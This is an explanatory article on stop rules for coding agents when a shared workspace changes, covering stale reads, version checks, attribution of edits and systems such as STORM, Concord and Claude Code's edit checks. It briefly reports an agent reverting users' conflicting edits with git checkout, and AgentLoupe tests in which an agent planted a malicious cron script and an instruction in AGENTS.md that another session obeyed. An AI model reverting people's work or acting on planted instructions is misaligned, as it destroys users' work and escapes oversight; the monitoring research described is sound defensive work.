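# Stopping AI agents when a shared workspace changes unexpectedly

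## The stop rule and the situation it is meant for

Some AI systems that edit files on a person's computer are instructed to stop when they notice a change they did not make. The best-known version of this instruction is a line in OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide*, published on 23 September 2025, which contains the full instructions for GPT-5-Codex, a language model trained for programming. The line addresses a problem older than AI, in which two parties work on the same file and one erases the other's work by acting on an out-of-date copy.

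Suppose a developer asks such a system to refactor a file named `billing.py` (reorganise the code without changing what it does). The system reads the file and works out how to split one long function into several shorter ones. Meanwhile, the developer spots a rounding error in the same file, corrects it in an editor and saves. The system then overwrites the whole file with a new version based on the text it read two minutes earlier. This erases the correction without producing an error message, and the developer may not notice until the wrong totals reappear.

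### Agents, harnesses and Git

An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as those for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model only produces text. When that text requests a tool call, the software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model receives for its next step. The agent therefore has only the copy of `billing.py` from its last read, and this copy does not update when the file on disk changes. Content in the context that no longer matches the files is called a stale read. The agent can discover a stale read only if a later tool result shows the newer text or the harness compares the copy with the file.

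The damage from a stale read depends partly on the editing tool. A patch tool such as OpenAI's `apply_patch` takes the lines to replace and some of the lines around them, and changes only the lines to replace. A developer's correction elsewhere in the file survives, and if the correction is inside the patched lines, the patch no longer matches and normally fails with an error. A tool that writes the whole file would overwrite the correction in either case. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 279,000 calls to editing tools and 46,000 calls to tools that write a whole file, some of which will have created new files, across almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions voluntarily shared by open-source developers. Overwriting a correction is therefore probably the less common accident. Patches can still cause a less obvious one, because if the developer had renamed a function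 that the agent's new code calls by its old name, both edits would survive and the program would break.

`billing.py` is part of a shared workspace: files or other state that the agent and at least one other person, agent or program can change during the task. A database that several programs write to is another. For coding agents the workspace is usually a Git repository. Git stores the history of a project as a series of snapshots, or commits, and a worktree is a directory that holds a checked-out copy of the repository. One repository can have several worktrees. An edit changes the files in the worktree at once but enters the history only when someone commits it, and programmers call a worktree with uncommitted edits "dirty". Four commands come up again and again:

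- `git status` lists the files that differ from the last commit, including new ones that Git does not yet track.
- `git diff` shows the uncommitted changes line by line.
- `git checkout` switches the worktree to another version of the project. Followed by `--` and a file name, it instead puts back Git's stored copy of that file and throws away the edits made since.
- `git reset` moves the current line of history to a chosen commit. With the option `--hard` it also overwrites the tracked files to match.

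The first two are the obvious way to look for someone else's edit, but they compare the worktree with what Git has stored. They do not show who made an uncommitted edit or whether it arrived before or after the agent's last read. An agent can use the other two to erase such an edit on purpose, as the agent in the example did by accident. Git keeps no copy of an edit that nobody has added or committed, so if the developer's editor has no copy either, the edit is lost for good.

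Agents use all of this routinely. Git and GitHub CLI commands made up 10.5% of the roughly two million tool calls in SWE-chat. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) planted conflicting edits in repositories where agents were working. One GPT 5.5 run inspected the edit with `git status` and `git diff`, while Claude Opus 4.8 typically reverted such edits with `git checkout` or a similar command.

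### What the rule asks for

The rule appears in a list of editing constraints. If the model notices "unexpected changes" while working that it did not make, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed".

Taken literally, the instruction requires the agent to stop all its work, not only its edit to the affected file, after observing a single unexpected change of any size. The agent must then wait for the user to decide what happens next. A complete halt that lasts until a person lets the agent resume is a hard stop. Agents otherwise seldom stop to ask questions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

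The rule applies only if the agent notices an unexpected change, but it includes no instruction to look for one. An agent that never re-reads `billing.py` before writing to it obeys the rule and still erases the correction. "Unexpected" is also vague. It presumably doesn't cover every change the agent did not make, because the same list includes neighbouring instructions to work with or ignore some of them.

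Nothing in the published instructions suggests that software enforces the stop rule. The Codex harness does enforce other limits. Its sandbox settings determine which directories the agent may write to, and its approval settings determine which commands need the user's consent. But in the mode that OpenAI tells the model to assume unless a message specifies another, the agent may edit any file in its working directory without asking, including the file with the developer's correction. Whether the agent overwrites that correction therefore depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

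OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers the later model gpt-5.3-codex, repeats the rule word for word and also bans `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user requests or approves them. Both guides offer their prompt as a starting point for developers who build their own harness around the model, so products other than Codex quite likely use the rule too.

### How often people and agents change the same repository

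A rule like this is worth its cost only if people really do edit while agents work. The most direct figure comes from Tan and colleagues, who analysed the SWE-chat data and found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions. They do not explain how they computed it, but the dataset's own breakdown points the same way. Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the code that ended up in commits. In 25.0% of sessions the human wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as understanding code or running Git commands. In a further 33.9% both wrote some, with the agent's share below 99%. The two add up to 58.9%. (The breakdown uses a release of September 2026, later than Tan and colleagues' analysis, so the close match may owe something to luck.)

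The figure shows that users and agents contribute to the same repositories, but not that they do so at the same time. At each commit, the logging tool behind SWE-chat works out who wrote each line by comparing the committed lines with checkpoints it saved along the way. This doesn't show when a line was written, so the user may have typed it before the agent started, between two of its turns or after it had finished. Most turns also leave little time for a collision. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 20 seconds and nine in ten take less than a minute and a half, although about one in a thousand runs for 55 minutes or more. An edit between turns can still do harm, because it makes what the agent read in the previous turn out of date.

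The share of sessions at risk could also be higher than 59.0%, because the count misses the accident that the stop rule is supposed to prevent. If an agent erases a user's correction, the correction never reaches a commit, and no line remains to credit to the user. Baumann and colleagues mention simultaneous changes to a file by a human and an agent as a source of error in their attributions, but they give no count of such cases.

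The sample is skewed because it contains only developers who installed a new open-source logging tool and published their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. The share of sessions in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. If that continues, edits by users will matter less, though edits by other agents could take their place. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent (a second agent that it starts itself), but that percentage does not measure how often the two worked on the same files.

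The situation the rule addresses could clearly arise in a large share of real sessions, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

### The software circuit breaker, and how the rule differs

At first sight the stop rule resembles the circuit breaker, a device software engineers have used for years. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the device popular. The device solves a problem that arises when programs call one another over a network. If the called program hangs, its callers wait for an answer, using up memory and connections until they fail too and bring down other systems.

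A circuit breaker is code that sits between a caller and a service and counts failures. Its three states take their names from electricity, where a closed circuit carries current. While the breaker is closed, calls go through. When failures reach a threshold, it trips and becomes open, and every call then returns an error at once without reaching the service. After a set interval it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds; otherwise it opens again and the timer restarts. The sample code in the 2014 article trips after five timeouts without a success in between, and allows a retry after a tenth of a second. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, describes a slightly more careful version, which counts failures within a fixed period and requires several successful trial calls in a row before it closes.

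The stop rule trips on one event and waits for a person, whereas a circuit breaker normally trips after repeated failures and then retries by itself. Some breakers are closer to the stop rule. Microsoft allows a breaker to trip on the first error if that error is informative enough, and recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary widely. The simplest breaker in the 2014 article has no half-open state and stays open until someone intervenes, like the one in a household fuse box.

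Still, the defaults differ for a reason. An overloaded server often recovers if everyone leaves it alone for a while, so it makes sense to wait and then check with a trial call. Waiting does not reconcile the developer's correction with the agent's refactoring. The agent needs to know what the developer wants, and usually only the developer can tell it. A circuit breaker watches for operations that fail, but the write that the stop rule has to catch in the example would go through without any error, so a trial write would be worse than useless as a test.

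A needless hard stop can also do more harm, losing a night's work if nobody is at the keyboard, whereas a breaker that opens needlessly may block only one service for a fraction of a second while the rest of the program keeps running.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "circuit breakers" for yet another technique. It trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful output, so that the output breaks off.

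### Five steps

To carry out the rule, an agent or its harness has to do five things: detect, attribute, decide, halt and resume. In the `billing.py` case, the agent or harness must first detect that the file no longer matches what the agent read, then attribute the difference to a cause. The change is external if neither the agent nor anything it started caused it. If the agent ran a command that started a code formatter, and the formatter rewrote the file, the change is self-caused, even if the agent did not foresee it.

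The third step is to decide whether the change warrants a halt, using a test called the trigger condition. A false stop is a halt over a self-caused or harmless change, and a missed change is an external change that should have halted the agent but did not. The developer's lost correction is a missed change, and it would have been one whether the agent had failed to detect the change, to attribute it correctly or to decide to halt.

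When the agent halts, it does not write to `billing.py`, and it stops everything else it has under way, including any test run or half-finished edit to another file. To resume, it needs an answer from the developer and a fresh read of the file, because the refactored version it was about to write still contains the rounding error.

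## Detecting that the workspace has changed

A harness detects changes by comparing the current workspace with an earlier record of it, called the baseline. A baseline taken at the start of the task shows everything that has changed since then. The accident with `billing.py`, however, depends on whether the file has changed since the agent last read it. To detect that, the harness needs a separate baseline for each file and has to update it every time the agent reads that file.

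### Six signals of a change

A file's modification time is the easiest signal to check, because the operating system updates it at each write and the harness can look it up without opening the file. A new time does not always mean that the text is different, since saving a file without editing it also changes the time. The harness can also miss a real edit, which does more damage than a false alarm. Some file systems store times only to the second, so an edit in the same second as the agent's read can leave the time unchanged. Programs can also set the time themselves, and copying tools often do so to preserve the original date.

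A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the whole text of a file. Two different texts practically never have the same hash, so comparing hashes avoids both errors. The harness has to read the entire file at each check, which is fast for source code but slow for a directory full of large data files. To identify what changed, the harness must also keep the old text. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes an agent framework that tracks a hash for each file. If the agent tries to edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it, the editing tool returns an error with an instruction to read the file again.

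With Git, a harness can check a whole repository with one command, by saving the output of `git status` and comparing it with the output later. However, this output lists the changed files but not what changed in them. If `billing.py` already had uncommitted edits when the harness saved the list, a further edit by the developer does not change the list, and the same is true of edits to new files that Git does not yet track. A usable snapshot therefore also needs the identifier of the current commit, the output of `git diff HEAD` and hashes of the untracked files. It still misses any files that Git is configured to ignore, which often include local settings, passwords and build output.

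File-system notifications report changes as they happen. On Linux, a program can use a service called inotify to watch a directory and receive an event whenever another program creates, writes, renames or deletes a file there. The watching program must run continuously and needs a separate watch for each subdirectory. If events arrive faster than the program can read them, the queue overflows and some are lost. On a network drive, inotify misses writes from other machines. The events also don't identify the process that made the change. Anthropic (2026) added a `FileChanged` event to Claude Code in March, which can run a user's script. The event's stated purpose is to keep environment settings up to date, not to protect edits.

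A version number is a counter that goes up with each write. Comparing two version numbers takes almost no computation, but some program has to update the counter. A database or web server can do this because every write goes through it. Ordinary files have no counter that programs can generally rely on, and if the harness keeps its own, that counter won't include changes the developer saves from an editor.

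The sixth signal is a patch that no longer applies, which needs no separate check because it comes from the edit itself. It shows that the lines the agent is trying to replace, or the lines around them, have changed. The harness gets this signal only when the agent tries to write, and it doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the file or in other files.

File signals are little help in detecting changes to other kinds of shared state. If the developer changes a row on a database server, nothing in the repository changes, so the harness has to query the database for a version or an update time, if the table has one. Changes to running processes are even harder to detect. A developer may restart a test server with different settings without touching any files, and the harness would have to record process identifiers and start times to detect the restart.

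Signals also differ in whether they reveal a change that someone makes and then undoes. Notifications record both steps, and a version number increases twice, for example from 7 to 9. Comparing hashes or Git snapshots from before and after shows no difference. The change still matters if the agent read the file or ran the tests in between.

### The version check

Databases have long had the same problem. One solution is to lock a record while somebody works on it, but a lock is awkward when an agent may take half an hour over its next edit. H. T. Kung and John T. Robinson published an alternative in 1981, optimistic concurrency control. It assumes that collisions are rare, lets everyone work without locks and looks for a collision only at the end. Applied to a single file, it amounts to a version check:

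1. When the agent reads the file, store the file's version, *v*, with the copy.
2. Let the agent work without locking anything.
3. When the agent submits a write, compare the file's current version with *v*.
4. If they are equal, write the new text and raise the version by one. If they differ, refuse the write and return the current text.

A hash can also serve as *v*. Suppose `billing.py` is at version 7, and the developer's editor and the agent's harness both write through a program that keeps the version count.

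| Time | Event | Version afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the file, and the harness stores *v* = 7. | 7 |
| 10:01 | The developer opens the file, also at version 7. | 7 |
| 10:02 | The developer saves the rounding fix. The versions match, so the write succeeds. | 8 |
| 10:03 | The agent submits its refactored file with *v* = 7. The file is at 8, so the write fails. | 8 |
| 10:04 | The agent reads the file again, including the fix, and the harness stores *v* = 8. | 8 |
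| 10:06 | The agent submits a new refactored file. The versions match, so the write succeeds. | 9 |

The developer's fix survives, and nobody had to stop or answer a question. The check accepts whichever write comes first, so if the agent had been quicker, the developer's save would have failed instead.

Whoever comes second has to redo some work, but this often takes an agent little effort. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that saves time by running an agent's likely next tool calls in advance. The system records the version of every file that a call reads and checks the versions again before accepting the result. If any have changed, it discards the result and runs the call again.

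### When a change slips in between check and write

The version check is safe only if nothing else can change the file between the comparison and the write. Suppose the harness compares the versions, finds that both are 7 and begins to write. If the developer saves a fix a few milliseconds later, before the agent's text reaches the disk, the agent's text overwrites the fix even though the check passed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

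The gap between checking a file and writing to it can be much longer than milliseconds. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a post on a personal blog, mentions that another tool could modify the file while the user is still looking at the permission dialog. A harness that checks the file only before showing the dialog could write to it minutes after the check.

The remedy is to compare and write in one atomic step, which no other write can interrupt. In a database, the comparison can be part of the write command:

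```
UPDATE files SET content = '...', version = 8
WHERE name = 'billing.py' AND version = 7;
```

If the developer has already saved version 8, no row meets the condition, and the database reports that it updated nothing.

Ordinary file systems have no equivalent command. A program can replace a file atomically by renaming a new file over it, but it can't make the rename conditional on the old content. Locks help only if every program uses them, and on Linux a program that doesn't take the lock can usually write to the file anyway. A harness can still repeat the check as late as possible before writing. *ctx edit.rs*, the source code of one editing tool, does this by reading the file a second time and comparing its size, modification time and hash with the values from the first read. A collision is then much less likely, but still possible.

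Web services avoid the problem because the server handles every write and can do the comparison itself. An HTTP server can attach a version label, called an ETag, to a document. A client replacing the document sends the label back in an `If-Match` header, and the server rejects the write with "412 Precondition Failed" if the document has changed. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, stores a `resourceVersion` with each object it manages. An update with an outdated `resourceVersion` fails with "409 Conflict", and the client has to fetch the object again.

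*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of such checks for agents, treats both as forms of compare-and-swap, an operation that changes a value only if it still equals an expected value. An agent using these interfaces can get the version check with little extra work. The harness has to keep the label from the read and send it back with the update, since servers generally accept an update that has no label without checking for changes.

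### STORM: checking everything the agent has read

A version check on the target file doesn't detect changes to other files the agent relied on. Suppose the agent looks up a function in `tax.py`, and the developer renames the function before the agent writes a call to it into `billing.py`. Since `billing.py` has not changed, the write succeeds and the program breaks. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents over shared text, calls ETags insufficient for the same reason.

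Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, extend the check to every file the agent has read. In their system, STORM, a manager agent divides a programming task among several "engineer" agents that all work in one directory. STORM keeps a version counter for each file. For each agent it also keeps a read snapshot $S$, which lists every file $g$ that the agent has read and the version $r(g)$ that the file had at that read. With $c(g)$ as the file's current version, a write by that agent is valid if and only if

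$$r(g) = c(g) \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ in } S.$$

STORM accepts a write only if nothing the agent has read has changed since the agent read it. If the target file has changed, STORM classifies the failure as a direct conflict. If another file in the snapshot has changed, such as `tax.py`, the failure is a stale dependency. In both cases, STORM rejects the write and returns the target's current text and a list of the stale files. For a direct conflict, it also returns a diff of what changed. The rejected agent then gets a short reservation on the target file, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's writes indefinitely.

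Dividing work by file does not eliminate these conflicts. In runs with four engineers, 91.4% of the manager's tasks covered a single file, yet half of the tasks showed signs of depending on other work.

The main experiment used Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python repositories in which the tests were kept but the code was removed, and agents had to rewrite the code. Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with a system that gives each engineer its own worktree and then merges the results. The scores are percentages of tests passed. "Average" weights all repositories equally, while "pooled" counts all tests together, so large repositories dominate.

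| Model and measure | Single agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, average | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, average | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, pooled | 20.7 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, pooled | 34.0 | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, pooled | 26.8 | 18.5 | 32.3 |

STORM beat the worktrees in every row. It also beat a single agent in all three pooled comparisons, but its average was higher only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen's large pooled gain is probably due to one big repository, babel, where the pass rate rose from 3.6% to 74.2%. On PaperBench, where agents reimplement the code behind machine-learning papers and a language model grades the result, STORM scored highest with all three models, 1.4 to 3.6 points above the runner-up.

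With Sonnet, going from two engineers to eight raised STORM's average from 71.3 to 87.1 and the cost from $199 to $429.

It is much less clear how much the version check contributed to these results. STORM's engineers also leave a short comment above each block they change, explaining the block's purpose. Without the comments, Sonnet's average fell from 82.5 to 70.9 and its pooled score from 46.2 to 26.6. The closest comparison for the check alone is a variant that used prompt instructions to keep the engineers out of one another's way, which scored 65.4 and 24.0. By that comparison, the check added 5.5 points to the average and 2.6 to the pooled score. With only 16 repositories and no error bars, differences this small could be noise.

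STORM's counters also register only writes made through its own file editor. If an agent changes a file with a shell command, STORM can detect the change afterwards by comparing files, but it can't block the write. A developer's save from an ordinary editor would presumably also bypass the check, so STORM as built suits a team of agents better than it suits the `billing.py` case. Tracking reads is no easier. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that S-Bus could not observe 74% of the reads in a programming workload.

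Even a complete check for changes would not guarantee that separate edits work together. In nearly all of STORM's failed runs, STORM had accepted edits to the same file from different tasks.

### Concord: repairing stale reads before the next step

A check at the moment of writing also misses agents that never write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent wrote a ticket and then rewrote it. A second agent read the first version and passed on its decision without writing anything, so the check never ran. This happened in 3% of the sessions of that type. A coding agent makes the same mistake when it answers a developer's question from an old copy of a file.

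*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes Concord, a system that repairs stale reads in an agent's context before the model's next step. When the result of a read enters the context, Concord records the file, its version and, if the agent read only part of the file, which part. When the file changes, Concord looks up every recorded read of it and marks those that overlap with the change as stale.

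Concord then follows a configurable policy. It can replace the stale text with the current text, add a warning to it, leave it out of later prompts or force the agent to read the file again. The prototype replaces the old text if the change is small, for example if the passage is the same length and at most about a fifth of its tokens differ. After a larger change, it removes the passage and requires a new read.

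The test consists of 40 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers each depend on facts from several documents. The experimenters falsify at least one of the relevant sentences and restore the original immediately after the agent has read it. The agent's context still contains the false sentence. Comparing the restored file with a hash taken when the agent read it would reveal the change, whereas a hash taken before the falsification would match.

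The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly. Without the falsified sentences, all three models got all 40 right.

| Model | No help | Notice that the file changed | Diff required before answering | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than the method that required a diff.

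The notice is the condition closest to the stop rule, since both rely on the model to react to a sign of change. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after the notice, and in 6 of 22 when it did not. Detecting a change and notifying the agent therefore achieves little if the agent keeps using its old copy.

The perfect score is weak evidence about ordinary programming because the 40 questions were built around the failure that Concord repairs, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee. The agents had no shell, and the prototype detects only writes made through `apply_patch`, so it too would miss the developer's save. It also doesn't correct any plan or summary that the agent has already based on the old text.

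### The check in Claude Code

Claude Code's check is much simpler. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, its Edit tool replaces an old string with a new one. The old string must appear in the file exactly as written, and only once unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. The agent must normally also have read the file earlier in the conversation, although models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 can skip this if they could read the file without asking the user for permission.

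Claude Code used to refuse any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent read it. Version 2.1.208, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates to 13 July, relaxed this rule. An edit to a changed file now succeeds if the old string still matches the current text exactly and unambiguously, and if reading the file needs no permission. Otherwise, the agent has to re-read the file first. When an edit to a changed file succeeds, the result includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that the agent can re-read it before making edits that depend on them. Anthropic does not document whether Claude Code detects changes by modification time or by hash.

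*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* distinguishes freshness guards, which test whether the data is still the version that the agent read, from predicate guards, which test only a condition that the write depends on. The paper leaves open which condition agents' software should check. Claude Code has in effect moved from a freshness guard to a predicate guard. This avoids refusals over unrelated edits, but if the developer has renamed a function elsewhere in the file, only the note can now prevent the agent from calling it by its old name.

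With the Edit tool, the rounding fix in `billing.py` would almost certainly survive, for the same reasons as with a patch tool.

The Write tool, which replaces a whole file, is riskier. Before version 2.1.228, every model had to read an existing file before overwriting it. Newer models can now overwrite most files without reading them first, under the same permission condition as for edits. The Write tool's documentation doesn't mention a check for changes made after a read, so it is unclear whether Claude Code would catch the accident in the `billing.py` example, where the agent read the file and overwrote it two minutes later.

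Shell commands can change files without going through either tool. In spring 2026, Anthropic addressed one common case by having the shell tool warn the agent when it runs a code formatter that modifies files the agent has already read.

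## Telling the agent's own changes from those of others

Comparing `billing.py` with its baseline can show that the file changed, but not who changed it. The file system stores the file's owner, permissions and dates. The owner is normally the account that created the file, not the one that last wrote to it, and on a developer's laptop the agent usually runs under the developer's account anyway. Git records an author for each commit but not for uncommitted edits.

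The Codex app has the same gap. According to OpenAI's *Review*, the pane where the user checks the agent's work shows the state of the Git repository, so Codex's changes appear together with the user's and any other uncommitted ones. The first question in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* is about files in the pane that Codex did not edit, and the answer is to use a separate view of the agent's last turn.

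The agent or harness therefore has to infer who made a change from other evidence. Mistaking the agent's own change for someone else's can lead to an unnecessary stop, and mistaking the developer's correction for a side effect of the agent's work can lead to the correction being missed.

### Changes an agent causes without recognising them

Many changes that follow from a tool call appear neither in the call nor in its output:

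- A formatter rewrites spacing and line breaks in every file it processes. The agent may not even have asked for it, because a repository can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. If the agent runs `git commit`, a hook may start a formatter first.
- A build produces compiled files and caches. Git usually ignores these, but some projects also keep generated source code in the repository.
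- Installing one package can change hundreds of lines in a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses.
- A shell script can edit any number of files and print nothing.
- A background process, such as a development server, may go on writing files long after the call that started it has returned.
- A subagent may edit dozens of files and return only a short report to the agent that started it.

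OpenAI's Codex prompt tells the model to halt at changes it did not make, but also has it make some of its own changes with commands that need not report what they changed. The prompt says not to use `apply_patch` for generated files or formatter runs, or where a script is more efficient, such as replacing a string across a codebase. In *Codex using Python to make edits to files*, a GitHub discussion, one user estimates that over 80% of the agent's edits go through Python and Bash instead of the editing tool, though this is a single complaint and probably not typical.

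An agent can also lose track of edits it made deliberately. When a long session fills the model's context, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. If the shorter version leaves out an edit, the agent may later find its own work but no record of having done it. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item, so developers who build a harness on it can't check which edits the item covers. The same problem can occur in a resumed session if the harness restores only a summary of the earlier work.

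### Subtracting the agent's own writes

A harness can resolve many of these cases by comparing the workspace with a baseline and subtracting the changes in its write log, which records what the agent's own actions changed. The log has to be stored outside the model's context so that compaction can't remove anything from it.

1. At the baseline, save the text of every file in the workspace. Call this state $B$.
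2. Log every change the agent causes, in order, including the effects of the commands it runs. Call the log $L$.
3. Apply the logged changes to a copy of $B$. The result is the expected state $E$, which the workspace would have if nobody else had touched it.
4. Read the files as they are now. This is the observed state $O$.
5. Compare $O$ with $E$. Any remaining difference is a candidate external change.

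It is only a candidate because the log may be incomplete. Once the harness or the user has dealt with the remainder, $O$ can serve as the new baseline and the log can restart empty.

Suppose that while the agent is patching `billing.py`, the developer raises a limit in `refunds.py`. The agent then runs `git commit`. Before the commit, a hook runs a formatter over the whole project, which fixes the spacing in three files besides `billing.py`. The numbers below stand for successive versions of each file's text.

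| File | Baseline | Logged change | Expected | Observed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `billing.py` | 1 | Agent's patch | 2 | 2 | None |
| `tax.py` | 1 | Formatter | 2 | 2 | None |
| `invoice.py` | 1 | Formatter | 2 | 2 | None |
| `report.py` | 1 | Formatter | 2 | 2 | None |
| `refunds.py` | 1 | None | 1 | 2 | New limit |

The subtraction leaves one file out of five, and it is the right one.

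The agent only asked for a commit, so the harness needs a way to detect that the formatter changed three files. It can take a snapshot just before and after each command and log the difference as the command's effect. This works well for a command that takes a second. But if the developer had saved `refunds.py` while the hook was running, the harness would have logged the new limit as part of the commit, leaving no unexplained changes. The method is useless for a development server that runs all afternoon, since every edit anyone makes in that time falls between the two snapshots. Formatters normally give the same output for the same input, so the harness can instead run the formatter on its copy of the expected state and check whether the result matches the observed files.

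### When the remainder is wrong

Suppose the harness logs only the edits that go through its editing tool. The expected state then contains the old, untidy versions of `tax.py`, `invoice.py` and `report.py`, and the remainder grows from one file to four. The agent made three of these four changes itself, but if it followed the Codex instruction literally, it would still stop and ask the developer about their line breaks.

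Claude Code's checkpoints record only some of the agent's own changes. Before each user prompt, Claude Code saves the files that its editing tools have changed, so that the user can restore an earlier state. According to Anthropic's documentation, the checkpoints do not track changes made by shell commands. They also omit most edits by subagents, except for certain tasks that run in the foreground during the agent's own turn. Anthropic built the checkpoints for undoing mistakes, where these gaps matter less, and it recommends Git for the rest. A stop rule that used the checkpoints as its write log would wrongly flag the agent's own changes as possibly someone else's after nearly every formatter run or package installation. They remain available when a session is resumed, until Claude Code deletes the saved files, by default after about 30 days.

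The opposite failure occurs when the developer edits a file that the agent has also changed. If the log contains only file names, the harness attributes all the changes in `billing.py` to the agent, including the developer's rounding fix. Claude Code's checkpoints, for example, normally don't capture a user's manual edits or those of other sessions unless they are in files that the current session has also edited. Restoring an earlier checkpoint could therefore remove the user's lines along with the agent's.

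To catch the rounding fix, the log has to store each edit as a patch, not as a file name or a full copy of the resulting file. Suppose the developer fixes line 80 and the agent then patches line 10. Applying the agent's patch to the baseline gives a file with the old line 80, but the observed file has the new one, so line 80 is in the remainder. A full copy saved after the agent's edit would already include the developer's fix, and the comparison would show no difference. Where the two edits overlap, the agent's patch may not fit the baseline at all, because it was written against text the baseline doesn't contain. The harness can't compute an expected state in that case, but the failed patch means that somebody else probably edited that text first.

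The harness has to subtract the agent's own changes from the observed changes before each write. Once the agent has overwritten all of `billing.py`, the file contains exactly what the agent wrote, so the expected and observed states match and the subtraction leaves nothing, even though someone else's correction has been lost.

### Stronger evidence of authorship

Subtracting the agent's own changes from all the changes leaves those made by others, but it would be better to record who is writing when each write happens. Linux can supply part of this information. Its fanotify service, unlike inotify, reports the ID of the process that caused each event. According to the Debian manual, a program can compare this ID with its own to recognise events it caused.

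A harness also has to recognise the processes its agent started, and any that those processes started. It could look up each writer's parent, then the parent's parent, until it reaches the agent or runs out of ancestors. But a formatter may finish within milliseconds, before the harness looks, and Linux eventually reuses process numbers. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the lookup by tracking processes with small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs mark the agent's process, and every process started by a marked one inherits the mark. When a marked process writes to a file, the file is marked too. The prototype slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

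Process ancestry alone does not identify every change an agent causes. An agent can schedule a job with cron, the standard Linux service for running commands at set times. Neither cron nor the job it starts descends from the agent, which may have exited long before the job runs, but the agent still caused the job's edits. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitoring tool that matches the model's network traffic to the system's activity, mainly by ancestry, closeness in time and similar text. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLoupe* that this tool would fail to trace such a job back to the agent.

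AgentLoupe, the tool built by Bao and colleagues, numbers each new request to the model and uses that number as a label. The label passes from a process to its child processes, to any file it writes, and to any process that later opens that file. In one test, an agent wrote a malicious script and a cron entry to run it. When cron ran the script, AgentLoupe used the file's label to trace it to the request that had produced it. In a second test, an agent planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and an agent in a separate session carried it out. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. It added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of three tasks with Claude Code, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often the labels are wrong.

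Passing the agent's mark or label from a file to any program that reads it causes a problem for a stop rule. Both tools are meant for security audits, where it is better to mark too much than too little. If the developer opens `billing.py` after the agent has edited it, the developer's editor picks up the mark or label, and a later save may count as the agent's work. The harness would then miss the change it most needs to detect. It could exempt ordinary editors, and AgentLoupe lets users exclude some sources and make labels expire, but this only helps when the agent and the person use different programs. In an editor with a built-in agent, such as Cursor, the same process may write both the person's typing and the agent's edits to disk.

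Other arrangements separate the writers in advance, so that less detective work is necessary.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Process number | Which running program made the write | Scheduled jobs, shared editors, processes that have already exited |
| Separate system accounts | Whose account the writing process used | A developer who runs commands as the agent, or the reverse |
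| Separate commit identities | Which name is on a commit | Uncommitted edits, and commits that contain someone else's work |
| One worktree per writer | Whose directory the change is in | Databases and other state outside the worktree |

Giving the agent a separate account adds little overhead and removes the need to trace process ancestry for everyday commands, since the formatter and the hook also run under that account. Permissions must be set up so that both accounts can write to the shared files.

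A commit's author name doesn't reliably show who made the changes. Git takes the name from a setting that any user or program can change. An agent that runs `git commit -a`, which commits all changes to tracked files, will also commit the developer's uncommitted correction and wrongly record it as the agent's work.

If each writer has a separate Git worktree, the location of an edit indicates who made it. The developer's edits are in another directory, so any unexplained change in the agent's directory is either a side effect or a real surprise. Whoever merges the two versions has to distinguish the writers' changes again, but by then both versions are normally in commits. Git doesn't stop a person or a confused agent from editing the wrong worktree, so everyone has to keep to their own unless permissions or a sandbox enforce the separation.

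### Recording reads and writes in three places

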